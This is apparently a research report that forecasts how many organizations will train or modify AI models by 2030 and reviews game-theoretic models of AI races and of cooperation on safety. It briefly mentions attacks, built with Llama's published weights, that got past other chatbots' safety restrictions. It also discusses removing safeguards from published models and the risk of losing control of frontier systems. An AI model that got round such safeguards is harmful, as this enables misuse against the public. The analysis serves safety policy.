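| 10^25 FLOP | 77 models | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 models | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning project that each year will add more models than the year before, but that the percentage growth will slow. They expect the number of new models near the frontier to hardly change, at 14 to 16 a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run, because that threshold rises as the largest run grows.

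Epoch AI started from the largest training run instead, and built its forecast in four steps:

1. Project the compute of the largest run each year, by multiplying the cost of the chip cluster by the chips' performance per dollar and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the result grows 4.6-fold a year.
2. Take the sizes of past runs from 2010 to 2024, each as a fraction of the largest run at the time, and adjust that distribution so that the expected number of models falls within a factor of ten of the largest.
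3. Project how many notable models developers will release each year.
4. Draw that many models at random from the distribution and count how many exceed the threshold.

Epoch AI ran this with three sets of assumptions.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Of those, near the frontier | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
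| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

The aggressive scenario is close to the limit of what is physically possible. Training all the models in it would take about 700 gigawatts of power in 2030, roughly as much as the highest published estimate of total demand from AI data centers. Epoch AI cut the cost of the largest cluster from $2 trillion to $1 trillion because the original version needed even more power.

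The median scenario also looks demanding because it needs about 50 gigawatts for training runs, half of the roughly 100 gigawatts that Epoch AI expected AI data centers to have. But OpenAI's final runs in 2025 probably used no more than about a twentieth of its compute. If other developers divide their compute similarly, final training runs will use far less than half of the world's AI power in 2030, and there will be fewer large models than the median scenario predicts.

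Epoch AI tested its method by using data up to 2022 to predict how many models would appear in 2024. Across four thresholds, the predictions were off by an average of five models, or 8.5 when the data stopped at 2019. An error of five is tolerable at 10^25 FLOP, since 17 of the models on Epoch AI's list came out in 2024, but it is large at a threshold that only a few models have passed.

Epoch AI's median forecast is 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2028, and Kumar and Manning's is 81 by the end of that year. Their similarity is weak evidence that either is right, because both relied on Epoch AI's database of past models and would share its gaps.

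### The record to late 2026

Two forecasts of the number of models trained at 10^26 FLOP look too high. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 models. Epoch AI's was about 30 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

According to published figures, only four models have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4 and now OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for training Astra, and his comparison with GPT-1 implies about 9×10^26.

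Some large training runs are secret, but an Anthropic disclosure in early December suggests that there are fewer than outsiders had assumed. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. His statement included models that had advanced the frontier of ability. The figure covers post-training as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

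"Most" still allows for some larger runs. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov argues that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, probably took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. But even if Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had each released three models above that threshold, the total would be 15, about half of Epoch AI's median.

The count also leaves out models that developers have trained but not released. Anthropic has plotted results for three such models from August, September and November 2026, and OpenAI for one from November. Epoch AI's forecast covers only publicly known models, so it wouldn't include these yet.

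Kumar and Manning's forecast of 77 models at the 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2026 may be close. Epoch AI listed 33 by mid-2025, twelve of which came out that year. At that rate of two a month, the total would be about 69 by the end of 2026. This is a weak test, because Epoch AI labels seven of those twelve speculative and nobody seems to have published a complete list since.

One reason for the shortfall at 10^26 FLOP is that the largest training run grew more slowly than forecast. If it had grown 4.6-fold each year after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest run by September 2026 would have used about six times as much compute as Grok 4. On the published figures, GPT-6 Astra used only 1.8 times as much. Growth was faster over the three and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, when compute rose about 43-fold, or roughly threefold each year.

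Companies also use their chips for other work. AI 2027 projected that the leading company would spend 35% of its compute on experiments and about 20% on training runs in 2027. Better methods also reduce the need for very large runs, as the Claude models show. A forecast that ties the number of large models to compute growth will be too high if developers use the extra compute for something else.

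The number of notable models has not grown as Epoch AI expected either. Its median scenario assumed that the number of these models with a known compute figure would rise by 18% a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 119 notable models of all kinds in 2023, 98 in 2024 and, even with late additions, about 109 in 2025. Epoch AI's conservative scenario, in which the number rises by three or four models a year, fits the recent record better.

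### What other forecasters have asked

Forecasting questions about training compute concern the largest run, and none appears to cover how many organizations will train models. For example, the research organization RAND runs a question on whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Under the rules in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), developers' statements take precedence over Epoch AI's estimates. In December 2025, forecasters gave an 81% chance that an American organization would do it and a 55% chance that a non-American one would, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*.

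The forecast for the United States now looks reasonable, because GPT-6 Astra came within about 10% of 10^27 FLOP. Nesov guesses that Anthropic will start a run of about 1.5×10^27 FLOP in January 2027, though it may not release the model by June. The forecast of 55% for other countries looks much too high. The largest non-American run on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, took an estimated 3.6×10^25 FLOP, so a developer would need about 28 times as much to reach 10^27.

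Traders on the prediction site Manifold were also optimistic about China. In the market *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China*, they gave a 73% chance that a credible source would report such a run before 2027. Only 13 people had traded, so the price is weak evidence of expert opinion. One trader who bet against it pointed out that Chinese developers increasingly train in Singapore and Malaysia, where a run wouldn't count.

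Chip supply is the main reason to doubt that many Chinese developers will soon reach the frontier. Of the AI computing power delivered since 2022, 72% went to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 was probably less than OpenAI alone was using. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, but the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule makes that harder.

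### From models to organizations

The simplest way to convert a forecast of models into a forecast of organizations is to divide by a past ratio of models to developers. The 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list came from twelve developers, an average of 2.75 each. At that ratio, the 81 models above 10^26 FLOP that Kumar and Manning forecast would come from about 29 organizations, and the 165 above 10^25 FLOP would come from 60.

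But the ratio rises over time. Sorting Epoch AI's list by release date shows how quickly:

| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Developers | Models per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| End of 2024 | 21 | 11 | 1.9 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 12 | 2.75 |

Of the twelve models added in 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made three each, and Meta and xAI made one each. The remaining model, Huawei's Pangu Ultra, was the only one from a developer new to the list. Established developers keep training new models, while a newcomer usually starts with one. Developers that stop, as Inflection did, stay in the total but add no more models. Each additional model is therefore less likely to come from a new developer.

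From the end of 2023 to mid-2025, the number of models grew about eightfold and the number of developers fourfold. Four is eight to the power of two-thirds, so this growth fits the formula:

D = 12 × (M / 33)^(2/3)

Here M is the number of models and D is the number of developers. A more pessimistic assumption is that one new developer will appear for every twelve new models, as in 2025.

| Forecast | Models | Organizations at 2.75 models each | By the two-thirds formula | At one newcomer per twelve models |
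|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) | 165 | 60 | 35 | 23 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) | 81 | 29 | 22 | 16 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, by 2030 (Epoch AI, median) | 235 | 85 | 44 | 29 |

The two-thirds formula is the most reasonable of the three, although it is based on only three dates. The fixed ratio does not account for a clear trend, and the 2025 rate is based on a few months in which only one new developer appeared. For 10^26 FLOP, all three methods depend on developers reaching that threshold in the same pattern as they reached 10^25. This has held so far, since the four known models above 10^26 FLOP come from three developers, which was also the position at 10^25 three years earlier. But a run of that size costs ten times as much, so the next eight developers will probably take longer to reach the threshold.

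The two-thirds formula doesn't suit the frontier, because a developer has to keep training larger models to stay there. Kumar and Manning forecast 14 to 16 models a year near the frontier, which implies five or six organizations at 2.75 models per developer. That matches the number today, but partly by luck. From Grok-3 onward, published estimates place only seven 2025 models near the frontier, about half as many as forecast, and these came from four developers: Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro probably belongs with them but has no published estimate.

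Developers near the frontier averaged fewer than two models each that year. At seven models to four developers, 14 to 16 models would imply eight or nine organizations. The forecast number of models and the ratio of 2.75 models per developer were both too high, so the errors roughly cancel.

### How much the largest run leaves for others

Kumar and Manning have to assume what share of all training compute goes to the largest run, and that share limits how many developers can match it. If the largest run takes 5% of the total, at most 20 developers could each complete one of the same size, compared with two if it takes 50%. In Epoch AI's median scenario, all training runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest, which implies a share of about 20%, or room for five equal runs.

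The limit is much looser for frontier trainers, who need only a tenth of the largest run's compute. If the largest run takes a share s of the total, the greatest possible number of frontier trainers is:

N = 1 + 10 × (1 − s) / s

If the largest training run uses 50% of all training compute, the other half is enough for ten runs a tenth as large, so there could be eleven frontier trainers. If it uses 20%, there could be 41. The largest run would have to use about 70% to limit the frontier to five organizations.

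The world's supply of chips doesn't currently limit how many organizations train their own models. The chips in operation at the end of 2025 could complete about 200 runs the size of GPT-6 Astra in a year, if nobody used them for anything else.

The largest training run's share of the world's compute could still limit how many organizations train their own models. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the world's compute grew at that rate and the largest run grew fivefold a year, the run's share would double every year, and a share of 5% would pass 50% in just over three years. If the largest run only doubled each year, its share would shrink slightly, leaving more room for others.

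### Ranges for 2030

The table counts organizations that will release a model of the given size in 2029 or 2030, excluding any that stopped earlier. From small base models upward, each category includes the larger ones. The first three ranges should each have about an 80% chance of containing the true number. The range for modifiers is closer to a guess.

| Group | Latest estimate | Likely range in 2030 | Most likely number |
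|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier trainers | 5 | 4 to 10 | 6 |
| Trainers above 10^25 FLOP | 13 known, perhaps 15 to 20 | 20 to 50 | 30 |
| Trainers above 10^23 FLOP | 70 to 120 | 100 to 300 | 170 |
| Modifiers | Thousands | 5,000 to 50,000 | 15,000 |

### Frontier trainers

The number of frontier trainers depends mostly on how fast the largest run grows, because that determines the cost of a run a tenth as large. The next table starts from GPT-6 Astra's 9×10^26 FLOP in September 2026 and projects four years ahead. It assumes compute prices fall in line with the 49% yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar, which would cut the cost of each operation to about a fifth by 2030.

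| Yearly growth of the largest run | Largest run in 2030 | Frontier threshold | Chip rental for a run at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.4×10^28 FLOP | 1.4×10^27 | $0.6 billion |
| 3-fold | 7×10^28 FLOP | 7×10^27 | $3 billion |
| 5-fold | 6×10^29 FLOP | 6×10^28 | $22 billion |

If the largest run doubles every year, many technology companies and several governments could afford a frontier run in 2030. South Korea's $3.4 billion budget for its frontier project could pay for a few such runs. ByteDance, Alibaba and perhaps one or two state-backed developers could join the five current frontier trainers, bringing the total to eight or nine.

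With fivefold growth, a single frontier run would cost almost half of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on all its compute in 2026. Three or four organizations might be able to afford that. Such fast growth also looks hard to sustain, since renting chips for the largest run would cost more than $200 billion.

Threefold growth, the average since GPT-4, is the most likely of the three cases. A run at the threshold would then cost about $3 billion in chip rental, and the research behind it would cost several times more. Most of the present five could pay that, and so could one or two Chinese companies if they can get the chips. Allowing for the chance that one of the five drops out because revenue disappoints investors, the most likely total is six organizations.

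It is already uncertain whether Google and Meta count as frontier trainers, because GPT-6 Astra raised the threshold to about 9×10^25 FLOP and neither company has a model with a published compute estimate above that. If their newest models used as little compute as most of Anthropic's, there could be three frontier trainers today. Counting by model ability instead of training compute would give a higher number, as it did in mid-2026.

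An agreement to slow down would also change this range. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and discussed the measure's drawbacks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

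If such limits kept the largest run at its 2026 size, the cost of a run at the frontier threshold would fall to about $35 million by 2030. Dozens of organizations could afford that, so a slowdown by the leaders alone would probably raise the number of frontier trainers well above ten. But developers could stay under a limit on loss and still use more compute, for instance in post-training, so it is hard to predict how the limits would affect the size of runs.

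### Trainers above 10^25 FLOP

The estimate of 30 assumes that every organization keeps its current budget while compute becomes five times cheaper, so everyone's training runs become five times larger. About 17 organizations are above 10^25 FLOP, and five or six times as many are above 10^23 FLOP, a threshold one hundred times lower. At the same ratio, runs five times larger would increase the number of organizations above any fixed threshold about 1.8-fold, which gives 31 above 10^25 FLOP.

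Another check is to count the developers close to the threshold today. An organization that trains a model with 2×10^24 FLOP now could reach 10^25 in 2030 on the same budget. At least six developers outside the known thirteen have already trained a model with that much compute: DeepSeek, Moonshot, the Swiss team behind Apertus, SK Telecom, the K2 Team and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. That makes 19, not counting developers that publish too little to estimate their compute, such as several other Chinese companies.

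Applying the two-thirds formula to Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2028 gives 35 organizations. That number includes developers that have since stopped training models, so it is consistent with about 30 active developers in 2030.

The chip cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run would fall from about $19 million to $4 million. At Arcee's ratio of total cost to chip cost, the total would be about $30 million, compared with $150 million today. Many more companies and governments could afford that. But a model trained with 10^25 FLOP will be far behind the frontier by 2030, and an organization that only needs a useful model will have better free ones.

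The number would reach 50 if typical budgets grew about three and a half times, which could happen if governments follow South Korea and Japan in funding larger programmes. It would fall to 20 if budgets shrank by two-thirds. The event most likely to raise it is a decision by the main Chinese developers, or their government, to stop publishing strong open weights, since some well-funded companies would then pretrain their own models. A sharp fall in AI investment would lower it, because private start-ups would lose their funding first.

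Kumar and Manning's estimate of the number of models is already uncertain, ranging from 103 to 306. The two-thirds formula converts that range to between 26 and 53 organizations.

### Trainers above 10^23 FLOP

The same calculation applied to the 70 to 120 organizations above 10^23 FLOP gives about 170. This estimate is less reliable because its starting number, from May 2025, is inferred, and because an unknown part of the growth since 2020 comes from better searching. Rahman and colleagues count only 11 models above this threshold in 2020.

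By 2030, the cost of chips will hardly matter for training runs of 10^23 FLOP. Renting chips for a run of that size would cost about $40,000, down from $190,000 today, and a university department or even a wealthy hobbyist could pay that. The number of organizations that train models at this scale will depend on how many universities, public institutes, national programmes and companies with unusual data still want their own base model when free ones are much better.

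Public funding is the factor most likely to change this range. If governments give researchers more time on public supercomputers, 300 organizations is plausible. If about half of the less secure national programmes close, as seems likely, and universities switch to studying other people's open models, the number could stay near 100. Legal rules that require companies to document all the data behind a model could also increase the number, because most developers of open-weight models disclose too little to comply.

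Developers could also stop publishing small models, since many have little to gain from publishing them. The count would then fall even if organizations kept training them. Epoch AI warns that its coverage is weakest at this size, where the real number of models could be at least four times its projection.

### Modifiers

No one has counted modifiers, so the forecast depends on an assumed starting point. If there were about 4,000 in 2025, growth of 30% a year would bring the number to about 15,000 in 2030, while 5% would give about 5,000 and 65% nearly 50,000. The available evidence doesn't establish the growth rate. Monthly uploads of fine-tuned models to Hugging Face peaked in April 2025, which suggests slow growth, but companies such as Harvey and Thomson Reuters began training after that and keep their models private.

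Most organizations that modify existing models will do light fine-tuning. Continued pretraining needs a large body of unusual text and a skilled team, so probably only hundreds of organizations will do it. Paid services such as Amazon's Nova Forge are making it cheaper. If Amazon or Mistral published customer numbers for their services, those could provide the first reliable count of these organizations.

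The number of modifiers would fall fastest if new general models kept erasing the advantage of fine-tuned ones, much as GPT-4 erased BloombergGPT's. It would rise if AI agents did much of the data preparation, experiments and testing. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would use much of its compute for such automated research by 2027. The same tools would help small teams, for whom skilled staff cost much more than chips.

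A ban on Chinese open-weight models would hardly change the number of modifiers, since most could switch to an American base model and still count.

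## Do more trainers make cooperation on safety harder?

More trainers make cooperation harder mainly when they are near the frontier and close to one another. Most new trainers are far behind, so counting them all overstates the difficulty. The number of organizations that matter depends on the harm. Between five and nine developers could now build a system more dangerous than any that exists, while thousands of organizations could remove the safeguards from a model that someone else has published.

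The argument that having more trainers makes cooperation on safety harder has three mathematical versions. One describes teams that skimp on safety to win a race, another the least careful member of a group, and the third how cartels hold together.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's ability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, so a weaker team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

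A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means ability counts for more than cutting corners.

The effect of an extra team depends on what the teams know.

- **Nobody knows anyone's ability, even their own.** Each team has a 1/n chance of winning. If it lowers s by a small amount ε, it gains ε × se/μ from a better chance of winning and loses ε/n from a riskier win. The two balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. An extra team never lowers the danger, because a team that is less likely to win has less to lose from a risky win.
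- **Each team knows only its own ability.** Weak teams gamble and strong ones don't. An extra team makes the others gamble more, but it also makes a weak winner less likely. At high μ the second effect is larger, and the danger falls.
- **Everyone knows everyone's ability.** The leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up. It sets s to its lead divided by e, or to 1 if the lead is larger than e. The average lead is μ/(n + 1), so each extra team shrinks it and raises the danger.

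The table applies the paper's formulas to an enmity of 0.5.

| μ | Teams | Disaster, no abilities known | Disaster, own ability known | Disaster, all abilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

When teams know only their own ability, five teams are safer than two once μ exceeds about 3.8, but at that point the danger has already fallen to about 5%. If enmity is below one-seventh, the formula implies that adding a third team lowers the danger at any μ. These narrow exceptions disappear when teams can see each other's progress.

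Two closely matched developers can race harder than twenty unequal ones. In a simple model, if the leader of two is ahead by 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader of twenty is ahead by 0.5, it takes every precaution. A team far behind has no effect on the leader's choice. The real frontier is close, with nine developers within a year's progress of the leader in mid-2026.

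### Does it help to know rivals' progress?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to skimp on safety, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close behind.

Safety warnings can also lead rivals to speed up. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders, but it also showed competitors what Anthropic could build. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that can publish proof of a danger and a rival that then decides whether to speed up. The rival speeds up if it thinks the lab is likely enough to be ahead. In the model, advanced labs stay silent more often because they lose the most when rivals speed up.

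Paying labs to report dangers leads to more warnings, but in most cases where warnings provoke rivals, it also makes each warning more likely to set off a faster race. Ding finds that voluntary warnings still reduce the risk of an accident if a lab's only reward for reporting is protection from that accident, because the lab would stay silent if it expected the rival's response to do more harm than the warning prevented. Outside payments remove that guarantee because they can give a lab a reason to report even when the warning raises the risk.

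Secrecy can make restraint harder to sustain when developers can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't respond, so more information can only increase their incentive to take risks.

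A safety agreement is more like the game in which firms can respond, and members need to know whether others are complying. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) also qualifies the 2013 result, finding that public knowledge of capabilities reduces risk except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

### What newer models add

Most of the recent models of the AI race have only two competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges this as a limitation, since the real race may include private companies and smaller countries. Two papers from 2026 vary the number of competitors.

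Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, looks at labs deciding how much compute to spend on research that makes AI more capable. A slower pace gives safety research more time. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the risk by more than a certain amount, which Gan calls its hurdle:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ is how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. The first term grows with N because each lab bears only 1/N of the danger it adds. The second grows with N because each lab has more rivals to take customers from. For three labs the hurdle is 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under a single rule for the whole industry.

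| Arrangement | Months to the end of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all labs | 69 | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 28 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 15 | 81% |

Gan took the figures for three labs from a scenario, so the table illustrates a mechanism and doesn't estimate real risk. It also assumes that an extra lab adds no danger of its own. If each lab does add its own danger, the competitive pressure on each lab peaks at three labs and then falls, but total risk still rises with every lab up to five.

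The number of labs also affects whether one lab can get others to slow down by slowing down itself. If one of N labs slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize for leading is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab is worth without it. Otherwise, they speed up. With two labs, the condition always holds. The prize must be more than 3 times a lab's worth without it with three labs, 15 times with five, and 120 times with twelve. A voluntary pledge by one company is therefore much less promising when there are many labs.

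*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a fixed pool of resources. When there are more firms in the model, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed. Above a certain number, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. Unlike Gan, the three economists expect rivals to slow down when one firm makes a credible commitment to caution.

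Experiments haven't settled whether having more competitors makes a race less safe. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play a race in which unsafe moves are faster but can make the winner lose everything. Adding competitors, from three players up to five, had no consistent effect, and some models knew the rules but lost track of the state of the game. In a similar game with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind chose unsafe moves more often. An unequal field may therefore make the leader's choices safer, but not those of a rival that still hopes to catch up.

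### The least careful actor

Some harms need only one careless organization. If each of n actors independently does something harmful with probability p, the chance that at least one does it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, this is 5% for five actors, 11% for twelve and 63% for a hundred.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that the problem arises even if everyone means well. Each actor estimates an action's value with some error, and the action happens if the most optimistic actor judges it worthwhile. Suppose the action has a true value of −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single actor then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile, and with four actors the chance that at least one goes ahead is about one-half.

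A single developer can release a model's weights, and nobody can take the release back. Actors who understand this problem should demand stronger evidence before they act. In one worked case, the best rule for two actors is to go ahead only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation for four actors.

The same arithmetic applies to agreements that need everyone's consent. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of accepting a standard, the chance that all of them accept is 77% with five developers, 54% with twelve, and less than 1% with a hundred. A standard for many developers should therefore not depend on unanimity.

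The formula treats actors as independent and equally risky, but AI developers are neither. They follow many of the same laws, read the same research and often build on the same base models. If a hundred actors share a single judgment half the time and judge independently the other half, the chance of harm at p = 1% falls from 63% to 32%. But when the shared judgment is wrong, they all make the same mistake at once.

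Differences in risk between actors matter even more. Suppose two of twelve actors each have a 5.5% chance of doing the harmful thing and the other ten each have a 0.1% chance. The average is still 1%, and the chance that at least one does it is 11.6%. The two careless actors alone create a 10.7% chance, so the ten careful ones add less than a percentage point. A safety standard would reduce risk far more if the two followed it than if the ten did. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) likewise argues that a few well-placed developers can be pivotal to the outcome.

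There is also the historical objection that much progress came from people who acted against the majority, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues concede this but reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on their concession. For AI, the objection is strongest for releases that let outsiders study a model and weakest for harms that nobody could reverse.

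### How an agreement holds together

Economists use a repeated game of price competition to explain how cartels survive. Suppose n identical firms agree on a high price and share a total profit of π each period. A firm that keeps to the agreement earns π/n every period. A firm that cheats by slightly undercutting the others earns all of π once, and then a permanent price war reduces every firm's profit to zero.

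Let δ be the weight that a firm puts on a dollar next period compared with a dollar now. Keeping to the agreement is worth π/n × 1/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth π. The agreement holds if:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The required weight is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five, 0.92 for twelve and 0.99 for a hundred. Cooperation is harder to sustain in a larger group because each member gets a smaller share from cooperating, while the reward for cheating stays the same.

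A period in this model is the time it takes to discover cheating, so faster detection can make up for a larger number of firms. If detection takes a year, twelve firms cooperate only if they discount future profits by no more than 9% a year. If it takes three months, the limit rises to about 42% a year. Doubling the number of rivals has roughly the same effect on cooperation as doubling the time it takes to catch a cheater.

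Cooperation can also fail because of mistrust. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five things that help companies cooperate on safety:

- high trust that others will cooperate
- large gains if everyone cooperates
- a small loss for a company that cooperates alone
- a small gain for a company that cheats while others cooperate
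- large losses if everyone cheats

Cooperation requires more trust when there are more developers. Suppose a company gets a payoff of 10 if both it and its rival cooperate, 8 if it cheats a cooperating rival, 3 if both cheat and 0 if it cooperates alone. It should cooperate if it thinks the probability that its rival will cooperate is above 60%. If there are several rivals who decide independently, and a single cheat spoils the outcome, the company needs about 88% confidence in each of four rivals, or 95% in each of eleven.

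Askell and colleagues also argue that cooperation is harder when the leading companies are close competitors and easier when they deal with each other repeatedly. An outside enforcer can help too. They suggest that the American nuclear industry's system of mutual inspection may have worked better than the chemical industry's voluntary programme because a government regulator could punish violations. When a regulator punishes cheating, whether an agreement holds depends less on how many companies have signed it.

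### Restraint also protects the company that shows it

In the price game, cheating puts the cheater in no physical danger. An AI developer that skips safety work, by contrast, makes a disaster more likely for itself as well as for others. Suppose the expected loss from that added risk cancels a fraction x of the gain from cheating. The condition then becomes:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/(n(1 − x))

If x is one-half, twelve developers can cooperate as easily as six could in the price game. If x is eleven-twelfths or more, none of the twelve gains from cheating, even one that cares nothing about the future.

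Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result for two firms. When the danger of running ahead of safety research is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and the firms restrain themselves without government intervention. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier because firms don't have to wait as long for the research to catch up.

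Profit alone may not persuade firms to hold back unless the danger is very high. Suppose profits would grow 40% a year if two tied firms raced at full speed, and safety research advances half as fast as the firms could. In the model, the firms then do better by holding back only if racing brings at least about a 20% risk of disaster a year. They count only their own lost profits, so society would want restraint at a far lower level of risk.

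*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could also lead two countries to stop developing superintelligence. In its model, a country still gets part of the payoff if its rival wins safely, so a moratorium becomes more attractive as the winner's advantage shrinks.

Self-protection gives labs less reason to cooperate on safety when the group is larger or more divided. In Gan's model, each lab bears a smaller share of the danger it adds as the number of labs grows. Labs also disagree about the risk, and the one that thinks it is close to zero has the most to gain from cheating.

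### The case for more trainers

Having only a few companies makes it easier for them to keep a safety agreement, but also to fix prices. Two or three companies that controlled the most capable AI could gain great influence over governments and over which views their models express. The racing models leave out these harms because the only harm they include is a disaster.

Vipra and Korinek present the opposite view, that a small number of developers is easier to monitor, and that a responsible monopolist would be better than breakneck competition because society would have time to respond. The argument depends on the monopolist being responsible, because if it isn't, no competitor can offer a safer model.

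If there are only a few developers, they may also make the same mistakes as one another. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that must decide whether to release an AI product now or test it first. The more similar their technologies are, the more likely both firms are to release too early, because a head start is most valuable when the rival's product also turns out to be safe, and similar products tend to be safe or unsafe together. The firms can also release too late, with each waiting to learn from the other's release.

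Vipra and Korinek describe how researchers used the published weights of Meta's Llama to design attacks that also got past the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Publishing the weights made the other companies' products easier to misuse, but it also exposed a flaw they had in common.

More trainers can mean more scrutiny, by the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. If each of twelve developers has a 5% chance of finding a flaw that affects everyone, there is a 46% chance that at least one finds it. But others benefit only if the finder publishes, and advanced labs have reasons not to. University teams and public institutes are more likely to publish because they have no commercial lead to protect. They are also a large share of the trainers far behind the frontier, where an extra trainer adds little to the race.

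An extra trainer at the frontier could even slow the race if it were cautious enough. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety ahead of speed can improve the outcome in some circumstances, partly because private rivals become more careful in response. National programmes that aim to catch up with the leaders as fast as possible would have the opposite effect.

Openness could also weaken the race. Gan calculates that if all labs published their findings immediately, they would slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none could get ahead. In practice, developers publish late and keep some research private, and rivals outside the agreement could use what they do publish.

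### Which number matters

The relevant number is the number of organizations able to cause the harm that a standard is meant to prevent.

| Harm | Who can cause it | Approximate number now |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of a system more capable than any before it | Developers at or near the frontier | 5 by compute, 9 by ability |
| Publishing weights that give anyone a dangerous new ability | Trainers of strong models | Perhaps 15 to 20 |
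| Removing the safeguards from a published model | Modifiers and skilled individuals | Thousands |

Five to nine developers are few enough for a safety agreement if they can detect cheating quickly. When developers publish weights, the least careful one matters most, so a standard that covers all but one may achieve little.

Under the repeated-game condition, thousands of modifiers could never keep an agreement, and even a tiny chance of misuse by each would add up. But modifiers can only misuse abilities that a published model already has or that they can afford to add. The original developer, when deciding whether to publish, and any company that hosts the modified model are therefore best placed to prevent that harm.

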